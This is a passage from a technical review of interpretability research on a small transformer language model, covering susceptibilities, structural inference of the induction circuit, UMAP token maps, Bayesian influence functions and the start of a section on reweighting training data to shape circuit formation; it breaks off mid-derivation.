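Heads with different functions can have similar final values. Induction heads and bracket heads in layer 1 both finish with low values, for example, but the timing of their rises and falls gives an algorithm more information for distinguishing them. A finished model also cannot show the order in which 1:7 and 1:6 formed, or that 0:7, whose final behaviour is related to brackets, once completed "Fitzgerald". The ablation and composition evidence for the multigram circuit also comes from comparing checkpoints.

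The argument is weaker for the specialisation on code, where the gap between heads 1:6 and 1:7 remains at the end of training. The full curves plausibly help with clustering, but Wang and colleagues do not measure this benefit, since they do not report how well the algorithms sort the heads from their final values alone.

Studies that did not use the LLC have also found that heads start alike and later change roles. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a competitive phase, in which all heads attend to the statistically most important positions, followed by a cooperative phase, in which they learn different patterns. In a simplified regression model, the paper traces this to nearly identical heads that converge on the dominant pattern together, until one diverges to learn a new pattern and the others compensate. *Which Attention Heads Matter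 for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that heads changed roles in every model it examined. Many function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples, at first scored as highly on induction as the specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose, and the study found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

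## Susceptibilities: how a component responds to a change in the data

The data-refined LLC measures a head on one kind of data at a time and needs a separate sampling run for each. A susceptibility measures how a component responds when the training data shifts slightly towards other data, and the samples from one run can be used for any number of shifts. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the idea from physics and applied it to the 3-million-parameter model in *Structural Inference*.

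### Linear response

A weak magnetic field $H$ magnetises a material slightly, in proportion to the field. The magnetic susceptibility is the constant of proportionality, or the derivative of the average magnetisation $M$ with respect to $H$ at $H=0$. In a simple model, the field multiplies the probability of each microscopic state by $e^{\beta HM}$, where β is the inverse temperature. Differentiating the average gives

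$$\chi_{\text{mag}}=\beta\left(\langle M^2\rangle-\langle M\rangle^2\right),$$

where the angle brackets are averages with no field present. A physicist can therefore predict the response to a field from the random fluctuations of the magnetisation without one.

For a neural network, Baker and colleagues replace the distribution over microscopic states with the localized posterior over weights. The field corresponds to a shift in the data, and the magnetisation to the rise in loss when one component's weights vary.

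### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Let $q$ be the training distribution and $q'$ another one, such as computer code. Mixing a little of the second into the first gives

$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q'.$$

If the average losses on $q$ and $q'$ are $L$ and $L'$, the loss on the mixture is $L+h\,\Delta L$, with $\Delta L=L'-L$. Now take any function φ of the weights, called an observable, and write $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ for its average over the posterior that uses the mixture. The susceptibility is

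$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

The posterior gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$ times the pull towards the checkpoint. Shifting the data multiplies this by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$, which is about $1-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)$ for small $h$. The new average, with its normalisation, is therefore

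$$\langle\phi\rangle_h\approx\frac{\langle\phi\rangle-n\beta h\,\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle}{1-n\beta h\,\langle\Delta L\rangle}\approx\langle\phi\rangle-n\beta h\,\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big).$$

The bracket is a covariance, so

$$\chi=-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

Every average on the right uses the posterior for the original data, so the experimenter doesn't need to sample the shifted posterior or retrain the network. To try another $q'$, they evaluate one more loss on the same draws. The shift only changes how much each draw counts. Draws with an above-average $\Delta L$ count for less and the others for more. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, point out that this changes the average of φ only if φ is correlated with $\Delta L$.

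The observable is a free choice. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for instance, always uses the loss on some dataset. To study a component $C$ with weights $v$, Baker and colleagues hold the remaining weights $u$ at their checkpoint values $u^*$ and use

$$\phi_C(w)=\delta(u-u^*)\,\big[L(w)-L(w^*)\big].$$

The delta function δ restricts the average to weights with $u=u^*$, so $\phi_C$ is the rise in the original loss when only the component varies.

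A susceptibility measures how a probability distribution around one checkpoint responds to a shift in the data, which may differ from what would happen if training continued on the shifted data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts susceptibilities with its own experiments, which perturb the optimizer and then let training continue. It also objects that the susceptibility framework does not address whether a response is reproducible.

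### The susceptibility to a single token

The shift can also favour a single token $y$ in a single context $x$. With $\ell_{xy}=-\log p_w(y\mid x)$, the per-token susceptibility is

$$\chi_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big).$$

The loss on $q'$ is the average of $\ell_{xy}$ over $q'$, and a covariance is linear in each argument. Averaging the per-token values over $q'$ therefore gives the susceptibility to $q'$:

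$$\chi=\sum_{x,y}q'(x,y)\,\chi_{xy}.$$

For this reason *Patterning* (2026) describes the per-token susceptibility as a density for all other susceptibilities. If $q'$ is the training distribution, nothing shifts and χ is zero. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that per-token values therefore average to zero over the training data, so each value compares one token with the average token.

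A small total can hide large values of both signs. Baker and colleagues added up the per-token values of two heads over about 163,000 tokens per dataset:

| Head | Data | Sum of positive values | Sum of negative values | Net value per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Web pages | 128,026 | −130,095 | −0.01 |
| 0:0 | GitHub code | 171,561 | −145,342 | 0.16 |
| 0:1 | GitHub code | 139,458 | −205,255 | −0.40 |

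Web pages make up 18% of the Pile and resemble the rest of it, so a net value near zero is unsurprising. The per-token values also help explain why 0:1, a previous-token head, responds more negatively to code than 0:0 does. The space token averages −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0, and it occurs about 43,000 times in the code sample. It therefore accounts for roughly 17,000 of the 60,000 difference between the two heads' negative sums.

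### A component with one weight

Suppose that a component has a single weight $w$, which is zero at the checkpoint, and that the draws follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. Let the component's observable and the token's loss relative to the average loss be

$$\phi=\tfrac12aw^2,\qquad \ell_{xy}-L=bw+\tfrac12cw^2,$$

leaving out constants, which do not affect a covariance. The linear term contributes $\tfrac12ab\,\langle w^3\rangle$, which is zero because positive and negative draws cancel. The variance of $w^2$ is $2s^4$, so the quadratic term gives

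$$\chi_{xy}=-\tfrac14ac\cdot2s^4=-\tfrac12acs^4.$$

With $a=2$ and $s^2=0.1$, three tokens with different values of $c$ come out as follows. The token's own loss has curvature $a+c$.

| $c$ | Curvature of the token's loss | χ | Average effect of varying the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | −0.03 | Raises the token's loss more than the average loss |
| −1 | 1 | +0.01 | Raises the token's loss less than the average loss |
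| −3 | −1 | +0.03 | Lowers the token's loss |

The first row is easy to check against the original definition. A variance of 0.1 results from $n\beta=4$ and a localization strength of $\gamma=2$, since $1/(n\beta a+\gamma)=1/10$. Mixing in a share $h$ of the token raises the curvature of the loss from 2 to $2+3h$, so with $b=0$

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h=\frac{1}{10+12h}.$$

Its slope at $h=0$ is −0.12, and dividing by $n\beta=4$ gives −0.03 again. At $h=0.1$ the exact average is 0.0893, and the linear prediction is 0.088. A negative susceptibility here means more of this token in the data would keep the weight closer to its checkpoint value.

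The slope $b$ contributes to the sampling error even though the exact susceptibility does not depend on it. With $b=1$ and 100 independent draws, the linear term alone produces a standard error of 0.01, as large as the susceptibility in the second row. Correlated SGLD draws make this error larger.

### Expression and suppression

Baker and colleagues associate a negative value with "expression", meaning that the component supports $y$ as the continuation of $x$. Noise in the component that raises the overall loss also tends to make $y$ less probable, as expected if the component normally helps to predict $y$. They associate a positive value with "suppression", meaning that the component works against $y$, perhaps by favouring another continuation. In a text that repeats "Prior Art", for example, several heads have higher values on the repetition, which they read as suppression of induction.

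They apply this reading after standardizing the values. The per-token susceptibilities go into a response matrix with one row per token and one column per component, and each column is rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without this step, a head with large values would dominate the comparison with other heads. Baker and colleagues also justify it by splitting the covariance:

$$\chi_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C,\ell_{xy})+\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C,L).$$

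The last term is the same for every token, so subtracting the column mean removes it and leaves the part that involves the token.

But the column mean also contains the average of that remaining part, so a standardized value of zero belongs to the average token in the sample, which the component may well support. For example, moving the weight makes the token with $c=-1$ less probable on average, so the weight helps to predict it, yet its susceptibility is positive because the weight helps the average token more. Gordon and colleagues also subtract each row's mean, which removes what all heads have in common and makes each value relative to the other heads as well as the other tokens.

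Expression and suppression are thus interpretations of a susceptibility's sign, not part of its definition. Baker and colleagues tested one way of connecting them to the network's mechanism. They multiplied each head's output matrix by the unembedding, which shows how each of the head's output dimensions would directly change each token's logit. If negative values meant direct support, tokens with negative susceptibilities should have had positive logit effects. They found no simple relation, as the fitted slopes were tiny and their signs varied between heads. The test was crude because it averaged over a head's dimensions, although each can be active with either sign. It also ignored the influence that layer 0 heads have through layer 1.

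### Relation to the learning coefficient

If only the component varies across draws, the average of $\phi_C$ is the component's weight-refined LLC estimate divided by $n\beta$. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of the susceptibility as the rate at which the component's learning coefficient changes as the data shifts.

The match is only partial, because the data-refined LLC uses the new data both to choose the draws and to measure their loss, whereas the susceptibility measures the loss on the original data. This difference can reverse the sign. In the one-weight example with $c=3$, mixing in 10% of the token lowers the average of φ from 0.100 to 0.089 but raises the data-refined estimate from 0.400 to 0.411, because the loss on the mixture is more sharply curved. A negative susceptibility is therefore not evidence that the component's coefficient would be lower on the new data.

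### Relation to influence functions

Influence functions are an older tool for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. They estimate how giving more weight to one training example would change a result, such as the loss on a test example. The classical version relies on the Hessian. The Bayesian version in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) instead uses the covariance between an observable and the training example's loss, estimated from several SGLD chains.

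When the observable is a test example's loss, this differs from a susceptibility in only one detail. Wang, Donoway and Murfet show that adding weight to a training example gives a covariance with $\ell_{xy}$, while a susceptibility uses $\ell_{xy}-L$, because mixing in more of one example reduces the weight on the others. For the study of circuits, the important difference is the choice of observable. Influence functions are usually used to find which data affected a prediction, whereas Baker and colleagues ask which data affects a component.

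### Estimating it from draws

The experimenter first runs SGLD chains from the checkpoint in which only the component's weights move, and records the training loss and the loss on the probe data or chosen tokens at every draw. A second set of chains, in which all the weights move, supplies the average of $\Delta L$. The estimate is

$$\hat\chi=-\langle\phi_C\,\Delta L\rangle_C+\langle\phi_C\rangle_C\,\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}},$$

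where the subscripts show which weights varied. The two kinds of average arise because the delta function is part of $\phi_C$ and does not affect $\Delta L$ on its own. (The delta function also introduces a constant factor for each component, which the estimator leaves out. Standardizing the columns would remove it anyway.)

This is not an ordinary covariance, since its averages come from two different distributions. Rearranged, it reads

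$$\hat\chi=-\operatorname{Cov}_C(\phi_C,\Delta L)+\langle\phi_C\rangle_C\,\big(\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}}-\langle\Delta L\rangle_C\big).$$

The second term depends on how a token's loss changes when noise disrupts the whole network, and this dependence is the same for every head apart from a scale factor. A token whose loss rises unusually sharply therefore gets a higher value for all heads, whether or not any of them suppresses it.

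A rough calculation suggests that the second term is larger. If a head's LLC estimate is 30 with $n\beta=30$, the volume law implies that $\phi_C$ has a mean of 1 nat and a standard deviation of only about 0.18. The covariance alone could produce the −1.49 that head 0:0 has on spaces only if the loss on a space, relative to the average loss, fluctuated by at least 8 nats between draws, which is nearly the full loss of uniform guessing. The second term could produce it with a difference of only about 1.5 nats between the two averages. Baker and colleagues observed that the heads' values are similar on most tokens, and this term may be part of the reason.

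For whole datasets, the probe distribution is 90% training data and 10% new data, because the checkpoint is more likely to lie near a minimum for this mixture than for the new data alone. Since the loss is linear in the mixture, this choice only multiplies the susceptibility by 0.1.

Their sampler settings were $n\beta=30$, γ = 300 and a step size of 0.001, with four chains of 200 draws for datasets and 100 for tokens. In the quadratic example the variance is $1/(n\beta a+\gamma)$, so

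$$\chi_{xy}=-\frac{ac}{2\,(n\beta a+\gamma)^2}.$$

For a given $c$, this is largest when $a=\gamma/n\beta$, which is 10 at these settings. Much flatter and much steeper directions both contribute less.

The theory behind the estimates is incomplete. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite a 2026 proof by Elliott and Murfet that the ordinary covariance estimator is unbiased in the limit of large $n\beta$ and small $\beta$, but they say its bias with a finite dataset is poorly understood.

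### The cost of separate chains

Every component needs its own chains, because its observable requires draws in which nothing else moves. Baker and colleagues put the cost at one checkpoint at roughly

$$m\,C\,(T+kF),$$

where $m$ is the number of components, $C$ the number of draws (around 100), $T$ the cost of a training step, $k$ the number of probe datasets and $F$ the cost of running the model forward on a batch. Extra datasets are fairly cheap, since they require no new draws.

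Measuring all sixteen heads and the whole model on every dataset took about 200 hours of A100 GPU time for 29 checkpoints. The per-token version took about as long for a single checkpoint of one model. Baker and colleagues report costs of about \$2,000 per checkpoint for Pythia-410M and about \$5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, which have 384 heads each. An observable that involves no component, such as the loss on a dataset, doesn't need the separate chains.

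### Checks against loss and ablation

Baker and colleagues compared the per-token susceptibilities with each token's ordinary loss and with the change in its loss after zero ablation of the head. Both measures are simpler and take less compute, but their correlations with the susceptibilities were negligible, so neither could replace them. In one legal text, repeated sequences stood out clearly in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in either of the other measures.

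They conclude that the susceptibilities contain information that the simpler measures lack. But noise would also be uncorrelated with loss and ablation, so this result cannot validate the measurement. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea of expression. If negative values marked the tokens that a head helps to predict, removing the head should tend to worsen the predictions of those tokens most. One possible explanation is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated head. Another is the term in the estimator that comes from disrupting the whole network.

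Other checks provide evidence that the susceptibilities are not just noise. Given the 10% mixture, averaged per-token values should be ten times the dataset susceptibilities. The two sets of values came from separate sampling runs, yet across all heads and datasets the fitted slope was 9.79 and the correlation was 0.958.

The values for the same token also vary with context in ways that make sense. For head 0:0 on scientific papers, the token "to" has two separate clusters of values, positive in ordinary sentences and negative inside LaTeX commands. For head 1:7 on technology forums, a slash has positive values in web addresses and negative ones in phrases such as "saving/committing".

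## Tracing the induction circuit with susceptibilities across training

A susceptibility describes how one component responds to one change in the data. Baker and colleagues collected many susceptibilities in a table, the response matrix, and looked for groups of heads that respond to the same kinds of text, a method they call structural inference. In the 3-million-parameter model, one of the patterns they found distinguishes the heads of the induction circuit from the others, and measurements at earlier checkpoints show roughly when it appears.

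### Rows, columns and loadings

Each row of the response matrix represents a change in the data, and each column represents a component of the model, here an attention head. The change can be more data from a whole dataset, such as legal opinions, or more of a single token in its context. Each entry is the head's susceptibility to that change.

After standardizing the columns, Baker and colleagues apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most from row to row, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each result is a principal component, or PC. (A PC is a pattern in the table, not a component of the network.) PCA rewrites the entry for row $i$ and head $j$ as

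$$X_{ij}=\sum_k a_{ik}\,v_{jk},$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the coefficient of row $i$ on the $k$-th PC and $v_{jk}$ is the component loading of head $j$. Heads with large loadings of the same sign rise and fall together along that PC. Reversing the signs of all the coefficients and loadings of a PC leaves the table unchanged, so only the contrast between positive and negative has meaning.

Because there are hundreds of thousands of token rows, Baker and colleagues also summarize the coefficients. They take the tokens with the largest positive and negative coefficients and compute the percentage that follow each of several patterns. These percentages are the data loadings. The patterns include word starts, word parts, word endings, spacing tokens such as spaces and newlines, and closing brackets. A token counts as an induction pattern if it completes a pair that already occurred in the same context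 and its usual chance of following the first token of the pair is at most 5%. That limit excludes pairs that bigram statistics would predict anyway.

### Modes of the data

Baker and colleagues justify using PCA with a mathematical account of patterns in text from *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025). Chen and Murfet arrange the true next-token probabilities in a matrix with one column per context and one row per possible continuation. They multiply each column by the square root of the context's frequency and apply singular value decomposition, the operation that underlies PCA. Each resulting pattern, called a mode, consists of weights on contexts, weights on continuations, and a singular value that gives its size.

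Suppose there are only two contexts, "thank" and "excuse", which are equally common. After "thank", the next token is "you" 90% of the time and "me" 10% of the time, and after "excuse" the proportions are reversed. The first mode gives each continuation a probability of 50% after either context. The second adds 40 percentage points to the favoured continuation and subtracts 40 from the other. The two modes have singular values of 0.71 and 0.57. Dropping the second would leave a language in which the context doesn't affect the next token's probabilities.

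Rarer patterns produce smaller modes. If a context has only one possible continuation, and that continuation never follows anything else, the pair forms a mode whose size is the square root of its frequency. A context with a probability of 1% therefore gives a mode of size 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01% gives a mode of size 0.01. Under certain assumptions about the model's gradients, Chen and Murfet prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below some threshold. The sampler's inverse temperature helps set this threshold, and so affects how fine a pattern the estimate can detect.

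Modes lead to a factorization of the response matrix. A shift in the data changes each mode by some amount, and a susceptibility is linear in the shift, so

$$\chi_{dj}=\sum_m c_{dm}\,p_{mj}.$$

Here $c_{dm}$ measures how much shift $d$ changes mode $m$, and $p_{mj}$ is the susceptibility of head $j$ to that mode. (Strictly, each $m$ pairs the contexts of one mode with the continuations of another.) Gordon and colleagues also write susceptibilities as a sum over modes. Both factors are unknown because nobody can list all the modes of a real language. Baker and colleagues use PCA to estimate them from the table.

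This argument motivates PCA but does not prove that it works. The derivation assumes that the shift changes what follows each context but not how common the contexts are, and a shift towards computer code changes both. The factorization is also not unique, because many pairs of tables have the same product. PCA chooses orthogonal directions that capture the most variance, and these may mix several modes, so Baker and colleagues claim at most to recover combinations of modes or a coarse version of them.

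### The components in the trained model

For the finished model, Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and analysed the two layers separately.

| | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Contrast between tokens | Contrast between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | None: all heads load alike |
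| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 against the rest |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets at the negative end | 0:7, 1:3, 1:4 and 1:5 among the positive heads |

Baker and colleagues interpret PC1 as word segmentation, since its tokens differ mainly in where they fall within a word. But the equal loadings could also come from the estimator's term for disruption of the whole network. This term differs between heads only in scale, which standardizing removes, so it would produce a PC with equal loadings even if the heads had nothing else in common. The term cannot simply be separating easy tokens from hard ones, because susceptibilities hardly correlate with ordinary loss. Baker and colleagues don't report how much of PC1 comes from this term.

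PC2 separates the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads from the multigram heads. This matches what Wang and colleagues had found by other means. Baker and colleagues conclude that structural inference finds the induction circuit, but they count the current-token head 0:5 as part of it, so the match depends partly on a wider definition of the circuit than usual.

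They read PC2 as the circuit expressing induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. This is true only in a relative sense, because induction patterns also have positive coefficients on PC1, which push every head towards suppression. For example, if an induction token in layer 0 has a coefficient of 3 on PC1 and −0.5 on PC2, and all loadings are 0.35 in size, the circuit heads have values of about 0.88 and the others about 1.23. Both values indicate suppression, but it is weaker in the circuit heads. The measurements show a similar pattern on patent texts, where values are higher for induction tokens than for tokens in general, clearly so in the layer 1 multigram heads and by a smaller amount in induction head 1:6.

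The values of the layer 1 multigram heads also rise with context length, especially after the tenth token. Baker and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the rise, but note that it fits with suppression of induction, since a longer context contains more pairs that could repeat.

PC3 is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues associated three of its positive heads with brackets, but the role of head 1:4 is unclear. It seems to specialise in verb-particle phrases and in patterns such as the slashes of web addresses, which Baker and colleagues suggest are brackets in a loose sense. The tokens on PC3 also differ more between the two layers than those on PC1 and PC2.

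### A circuit in a small share of the variance

The circuit's PC accounts for less than 2% of the variance in layer 0 and less than half a percent in layer 1. The main reason is that the heads respond so similarly. If PC1 has exactly equal loadings on eight standardized columns with an average correlation of $r$, its share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+7r}{8}.$$

PC1's shares of 95.34% in layer 0 and 99.14% in layer 1 correspond to average correlations of about 0.95 and 0.99. All differences between heads fall within the remaining 4.66% and 0.86%. An even split of that remainder among the other seven PCs would give each 14%. PC2 stands out clearly, with 39% in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1, while PC3 is close to an even share at 16% and 13%.

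The circuit could still matter a lot to the model even if its share of the variance is small. Variance measures how much susceptibilities differ between tokens, which has no direct connection to how much the loss would rise without the circuit.

PC2's small share of the variance makes it more vulnerable to error. In layer 1, PC2 moves a typical head's value by only about $\sqrt{0.0039}\approx0.06$ standard deviations. Baker and colleagues got stable loadings when they repeated the analysis on ten different samples of tokens, but this only tests whether the loadings depend on the choice of tokens, and would not reveal an error in the SGLD draws that affected all the samples alike.

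The other training runs provide stronger evidence. In all four seeds, the heads with positive loadings on PC2 matched the induction circuit, though different heads make up the circuit in each. In seed 2, for example, the heads are 0:1, 0:6 and 1:0. Matches in both layers across all four seeds would be very unlikely to result from noise.

*Embryology of a Language Model*, the later study of the same network, puts both layers in one table, which makes the pattern less clean. PC2 mostly separates the layers, with broadly positive loadings on layer 0 and negative ones on layer 1. The circuit is still visible within each layer, because the previous-token and current-token heads have the highest loadings in layer 0 and the induction heads have the least negative ones in layer 1. The other seeds show the same arrangement. It would be hard to identify the circuit from this PC without labels for the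 heads, whereas analyzing the layers separately divides the heads by sign.

### Which heads change together

Baker and colleagues also ran a PCA across all of training. They measured each head's susceptibility to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 49,900. Each dataset's trajectory has 29 rows, with one number per head. They stacked all the trajectories into one table, standardized its columns and analysed both layers together.

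Three principal components explain 98% of the variance, with shares of 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63%. The first again loads similarly on all heads. The second loads strongly and positively on 0:1, one of the previous-token heads, and negatively on the six multigram heads of layer 1. The third loads positively on 0:0 and 0:5 and negatively on 0:2, 0:7 and the two induction heads.

Differences between heads account for more of the variance here than they do in the per-token analysis at the end of training. This may be because each entry now averages over a whole dataset, or because the heads also differ in when they change.

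Baker and colleagues present this analysis as a check on the result for single tokens, and it again separates the induction heads from the multigram heads in layer 1. It gives less support to a single circuit across both layers, since the previous-token head 0:1 and the induction heads stand out on different PCs. The loadings show which heads have susceptibilities that vary together across datasets and checkpoints, but not the training step at which any group formed.

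### Maps of tokens at four checkpoints

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows tokens instead of heads. At each checkpoint, every token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which are its coordinates in a 16-dimensional space. Two tokens are close together if the heads respond to them in similar ways. The study took 260,000 tokens from 13 datasets, standardized the susceptibilities for each head, and plotted the tokens with UMAP, a method designed to keep each point near its original neighbours when reducing the number of dimensions. The study coloured the points by token pattern, which UMAP didn't use to place them.

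| Step | End of stage | Appearance of the map |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | LM1 | A long, thin body with the patterns mixed together |
| 9,000 | LM3 | Word starts and word endings have moved towards opposite ends; a cluster of spacing tokens has broken off |
| 17,500 | LM4 | A thicker body, with induction patterns on one side and word endings on the other |
| 49,900 | LM5 | Clear bands of colour, with a fin of spacing tokens |

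The length of the body corresponds to PC1 and its thickness to PC2. At step 900, PC1 accounts for 98.81% of the variance, so the body is thin. The thickening comes from the induction tokens. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, PC2's share of the variance among these tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. This interval almost coincides with LM4, the stage when the induction heads' prefix-matching scores rise.

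The four checkpoints were chosen to fit the stages of the LLC curve, so the maps cannot confirm where the boundaries are. The average susceptibility of induction tokens, plotted for each head throughout training, is a better indicator of timing. It is small and negative until about step 2,000, then rises slowly, and starts to rise rapidly some time before step 10,000. The composition scores between previous-token and induction heads follow a similar course, rising gradually from around step 2,000 and changing slope near step 8,500. Susceptibilities therefore seem to reflect both the early preparation of the circuit and its completion, although the study does not test how precisely the curves match.

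The average susceptibility for induction tokens rises as the model learns to predict them, which is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of a positive value as suppression. One explanation is that the multigram heads increasingly oppose induction, as Baker and colleagues suggest for the finished model. Another is that disrupting the network worsens predictions of these tokens more than before, because the model now predicts them well, and that the estimator carries this effect into every head's susceptibility. Neither explanation would affect the timing of the change, but only the first would mean that heads work against the circuit.

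### The spacing fin

The study's main new finding is about spacing tokens, which are common because the tokenizer often represents a space as a separate token. At first these tokens are spread along the whole body. From about step 1,000 their average susceptibility falls in both layers, and they drift towards the end of the body where word starts are. By step 9,000 a cluster of them has separated completely from the body. The cluster rejoins the body at one end by step 17,500 and at the other by the end of training. The study calls the final form of this cluster the spacing fin.

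Tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, as in indented code. Tokens further out along the fin follow longer runs on average, and some at the edge follow hundreds of spaces. The study infers that the model has developed a way to distinguish and count spacing tokens, perhaps one spread over many heads. It does not fully explain the mechanism.

The heads respond differently depending on the length of a run of spaces. The model may be counting the spaces, but it could also produce a similar gradient without representing a number, simply by becoming more confident of another space as the run continues. Head 0:0 is an obvious place to look for the mechanism, since Wang and colleagues saw it attend to all the single spaces in the preceding text at step 8,500, about when the cluster breaks off. Experiments that alter the training data test the fin more directly than the maps do.

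The fin is a useful example of discovery, even without a known mechanism. The researchers noticed a large change in the map and then examined which tokens were involved, without first having to design a score for spaces. They did need to colour the tokens by pattern, however, and a structure that cut across their eight patterns would have been harder to see.

### What UMAP can distort

UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so two groups that are far apart on the map may be close in the original space, or the reverse. UMAP also tends to spread points evenly, which can make dense and sparse regions look alike. If the number of neighbours per point is set too low, it can split a continuous cloud into clusters that aren't in the data.

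The researchers guarded mainly against false clusters. Their published UMAP maps used 45 neighbours per point, but they also redrew the maps with values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear every time. To reach the equivalent of 8,000, they used 1,000 neighbours on an eighth of the data. The detached cluster at step 9,000 stayed separate when they raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125. Changing how tightly UMAP packs neighbouring points made little difference.

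The separation of induction tokens does not depend on UMAP, because it also appears in the variance along PC2 and in the average susceptibilities, which are both computed from the original vectors. The average susceptibilities of spacing tokens change steadily as the minimum number of preceding spacing tokens rises from 1 to 80, which directly supports the dependence on run length.

There is weaker evidence that the fin is a separate shape. In a plot of the first three PCs, its tokens form a dense cluster inside the main body, so whatever separates them must lie in PC4 or beyond. Those PCs explain at most 0.33% of the variance each and 1.6% in total. The fin could still be real, since the induction circuit also appeared in a small share of the variance, but the map gives little idea of how large the difference is. The way the cluster detaches and reattaches depends even more on UMAP, because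 small shifts in a few neighbours can change whether two groups of points touch on the map.

Comparing seeds supports the same distinction. All four models end with similar bands of colour, a similar contrast between induction patterns and word endings, and a spacing fin. Their average susceptibilities also follow similar curves, and those for induction patterns in layer 1 are especially regular. But the spacing tokens break away from the body only in seeds 1 and 2, so the fin can form without this detachment. The study judged these similarities by eye and used the same checkpoints for every seed, even though the stage boundaries differ slightly. It calls the shared layout a universal "body plan", which is a strong claim to base on four copies of one small architecture trained on the same data.

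### How examples influence one another over time

Researchers can also follow Bayesian influence functions through training. Here the observable is the loss on another example instead of a component's:

$$\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j).$$

A negative value means that more of example $i$ would help the model with example $j$. Most work on influence assigns each pair of examples a single value at the end of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the value should change as a model passes through stages, and may change sign.

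Their argument concerns a posterior divided between two solutions, with a share π in the first and 1 − π in the second. If the two solutions have different average losses on each example, the covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\text{average covariance within the solutions}+\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are the differences in average loss. The second term is largest when the posterior is evenly divided. Suppose the covariance within each solution is −0.02, and the second solution improves the loss on the two examples by 0.6 and 0.5 nats. Before the transition, the influence is +0.02, so example $i$ slightly harms example $j$. At the midpoint the second term is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, and the influence becomes −0.055. Afterwards it returns to +0.02. The examples with the sharpest peaks are those on which the two solutions disagree most.

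Lee and colleagues tested these predictions in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first distinguishes animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it learns the first distinction, the dog example helps it learn the sparrow, because both are animals. When it starts to separate mammals from birds, the dog example makes it worse on the sparrow. The peaks in influence occur when the network's internal representations of the two groups split.

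The estimates agreed with an exact calculation for this network and with retraining. When Lee and colleagues left one example out of the entire run, the losses on the others differed from the normal run in a pattern over time similar to the estimates. When they left an example out only during a short window, the effect was largest if the window covered the estimated peak. The timing of an example therefore affects learning, at least in a network simple enough to solve by hand.

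For language models, they used checkpoints from the public Pythia family and averaged the influence between classes of tokens. Influence between induction tokens begins to grow at about step 128, strengthens for roughly 30,000 steps, and then appears to decline. Lee and colleagues note that Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that the induction circuit itself develops similarly in Pythia models. In a small language model they trained from scratch, the influence of induction patterns also rose sharply while the circuit was forming.

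Brackets are an example of a change of sign. Very early in training, opening brackets help the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this relationship soon reverses as the model learns to tell the two apart. This resembles the case of the dog and the sparrow, where examples of one help the model with the other only until it has to distinguish between them.

The fit with the theory is looser in language models than in the linear network. The theory predicts a peak in the middle of a transition, but influence between induction tokens in Pythia grows over tens of thousands of steps and peaks when the circuit is strongest, well after it starts to form. Each measurement samples around a single checkpoint and may never reach a second solution, so a peak could have some other cause. Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical weakness of their approach is the gap between Bayesian learning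 and ordinary training. Their influence values cover the whole network, so they can show when the model's handling of induction patterns changes but not which heads are responsible.

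## Changing the training data to speed up or delay a circuit

Susceptibilities and the induction circuit change together during training, but so does almost everything else in the network. An intervention is a stronger test than this correlation because the researcher can change one thing and hold the rest constant. If susceptibilities describe how data shape a circuit, giving more weight to the tokens they identify should make the circuit form earlier, and giving those tokens less weight should delay it. George Wang and Daniel Murfet tested this in *Patterning* (ICML 2026). Patterning is their name for using measured susceptibilities to choose training data that changes which structure forms, or when.

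### From a desired change to new weights on the data

Let $\mu$ be a list of posterior averages, one per observable, such as the expected rise in loss when a given head varies. Let $dh$ list the change in the weight of each token in the training data. To first order, and leaving out a factor of $n\beta$,

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,$$

where χ is the response matrix, here with heads as rows and tokens as columns. Structural inference uses this equation to go from data to heads. Patterning starts with a target for the heads and solves for the data:

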